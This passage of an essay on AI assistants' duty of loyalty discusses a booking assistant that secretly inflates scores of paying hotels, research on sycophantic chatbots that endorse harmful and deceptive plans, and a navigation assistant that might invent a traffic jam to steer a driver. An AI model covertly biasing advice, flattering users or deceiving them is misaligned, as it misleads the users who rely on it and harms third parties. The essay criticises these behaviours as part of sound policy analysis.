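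The model contains no data about real people, and some of its conclusions follow from its assumptions. It assumes that people are better off when their values suit their surroundings, so in the model any pull towards the past leaves them worse off if the surroundings keep changing. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary. The model's assistant also never tells its user anything new, whereas the chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved people away from their first leanings by giving them information.

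Faster learning is not always better, either. If an app for quitting drinking updated its estimate of what a user wants without any lag, it would treat a weak moment at midnight as a sign that the user no longer wanted to quit.

### Advice that somebody else has paid for

An assistant may understand its user's values perfectly and still serve someone else's. Manzini and colleagues, for example, describe a booking assistant that favours companies that have paid.

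Suppose a booking assistant scores hotels from 0 to 1 by how well they suit the traveller, then secretly adds 0.10 to the scores of hotels that pay. The best hotel scores 0.80 and doesn't pay. Another scores 0.75 and does, so the assistant raises its score to 0.85 and books it. A poor hotel that scored 0.60 would still lose with 0.70. The hidden bonus changes the result only when a paying hotel is nearly as good as the best one, so the traveller has a pleasant stay and no reason to suspect anything. If the switch costs each traveller €5, nobody will bother to investigate, but a million such bookings would cost travellers €5 million in total.

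An advertisement beside the answer may distract the traveller, but the answer can still reflect what they want. If a payment changes the score, however, it corrupts the answer itself. A company can promise that payments won't change the score, but users can't check this from the answers they get, so an auditor would have to.

Labels may protect people less than one would hope. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed people the same advice but told some it came from a human and others it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but sycophantic advice affected their judgment just as much. A "sponsored" label gives a more specific reason for doubt, so it might work better. To find out, researchers would have to record which hotel people book as well as whether they notice the label, because people could notice it and still book the sponsor's hotel.

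A company funded by subscriptions instead of advertising would still have a conflict of interest. It wants users to come back, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were 13% more willing to return to an AI that took their side. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that this incentive to side with users has a limit, since extra sycophancy put users off.

### The case for a duty of loyalty

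Lawyers and trustees have to put their clients' interests before their own, largely because clients can't check the work and have a lot to lose. People who trust an assistant with their bookings, money or health are in a similar position. A duty of loyalty would forbid a deployer to let its own interests, or a sponsor's, secretly influence the advice. The duty would apply to the deployer because an assistant can't have duties on the motive-based view, and nobody could sue it.

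A duty that courts could enforce would give users the kind of confidence patients get from a hospital's rules, whatever its staff's motives. It would also go further than a duty to disclose, which leaves users to work out how much a sponsor's money has affected each recommendation.

The duty of loyalty has to be to the goals a user endorses rather than to the user's present wishes, since a sycophantic assistant would serve those wishes best. A loyal assistant would sometimes have to disagree with the user, as good lawyers do when they tell clients that they are going to lose. It would also have to ask from time to time whether the user's goals had changed.

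Not every persuasive system should have such a duty. Users don't expect loyalty from a shop's chatbot, and the campaign's chatbot can't be loyal to the baker while it argues for the tax. A reasonable rule would impose the duty on any deployer that presents its system as the user's adviser or friend. The campaign could avoid the duty by presenting its chatbot as an advocate, but an insurer that offered patients "your personal health coach" would take it on.

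### Where other people would be harmed

Loyalty to a user can be unfair to other people. In a quarrel between friends, an assistant that serves only one of them may help to end the friendship. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When participants wrote to the other person afterwards, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions they were given, which included plans to deceive people and break the law. An assistant's loyalty shouldn't extend to supporting such actions, just as a lawyer's doesn't extend to forging evidence.

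Harder cases arise when no single choice does much harm. Suppose 1,000 drivers want to take route A every morning. If navigation systems send 100 of them along route B, those drivers lose 8 minutes each, and the other 900 save one minute each because route A is clearer. The net saving is 900 − 800 = 100 minutes. An assistant that put its own driver first on every trip would keep that driver on route A, and if every assistant did the same, all 1,000 drivers would be stuck in the heavier traffic.

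If the same 100 drivers had to take route B every day, they would have a good reason to object. But if the drivers took turns, each would lose 8 minutes on one day in ten and save one minute on each of the other nine, for a net gain of one minute every ten days. Drivers could accept this arrangement on reflection, even though it goes against their wishes on the day they take route B. It would therefore meet the sincerity requirement, as long as the assistant told them when it was their turn.

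Other cases don't depend on the user's agreement. Suppose a short cut past a primary school would save the driver three minutes, and she would still want it after hearing every argument about the children's safety. The assistant may leave that route out, because she can't accept the risk on the children's behalf. It should tell her that it did so and why, instead of inventing a traffic jam to deter her.
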